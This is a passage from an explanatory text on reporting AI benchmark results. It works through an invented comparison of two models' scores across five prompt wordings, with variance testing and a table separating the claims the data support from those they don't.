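The example gives stronger evidence that the models differ in sensitivity than that they differ in accuracy. The variance of A's scores is 20 times that of B's (10 against 0.5). By a standard F test, a ratio this extreme would occur only about 1% of the time if the models were equally sensitive. The 1% is approximate because the test assumes normal and independent scores.

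| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Models | A and B, each with its exact version, provider and test dates |
| Items | 1,000 four-option questions about images; list of item numbers published |
| Exact prompts | q1 to q5, printed in full above; uppercase labels with full stops, line breaks between options, no system message |
| How the prompts were chosen | Drawn at random before testing from 40 instructions that ask for only a letter; two people checked that all 40 keep the task the same |
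| Settings | Temperature 0, hidden reasoning off, original image files, limit of 16 tokens; one run per prompt |
| Scorer | Exact match, then a model extractor with a fixed prompt; a person checked 100 replies per model under each prompt |
| Coverage | A: 99.1% to 99.8%; B: 99.6% to 100% |
| Mean score | A: 62%; B: 60% |
| Score under the benchmark's original prompt (q1) | A: 62%; B: 60% |
| Spread (standard deviation; range) | A: 3.2 points; 58% to 66%. B: 0.7 points; 59% to 61% |
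| Flip rate over five prompts | A: 24%; B: 27% |
| Noise floor over five runs of q1 | A: 6%; B: 7% |
| Paired difference, A minus B | +2 points; A ahead on three prompts, B on one, one tie |
| 95% interval for prompt choice | −2.7 to 6.7 points |
| 95% interval for prompts and items | About −3.9 to 7.9 points |
| Claim the data support | A averaged 2 points more than B on these prompts, but the test doesn't establish which model would score higher on average over similar prompts. A's score depends more on the wording of the instruction. |
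| Claims the data don't support | That A is the better model; that A and B are equally accurate; anything about prompts that allow reasoning |
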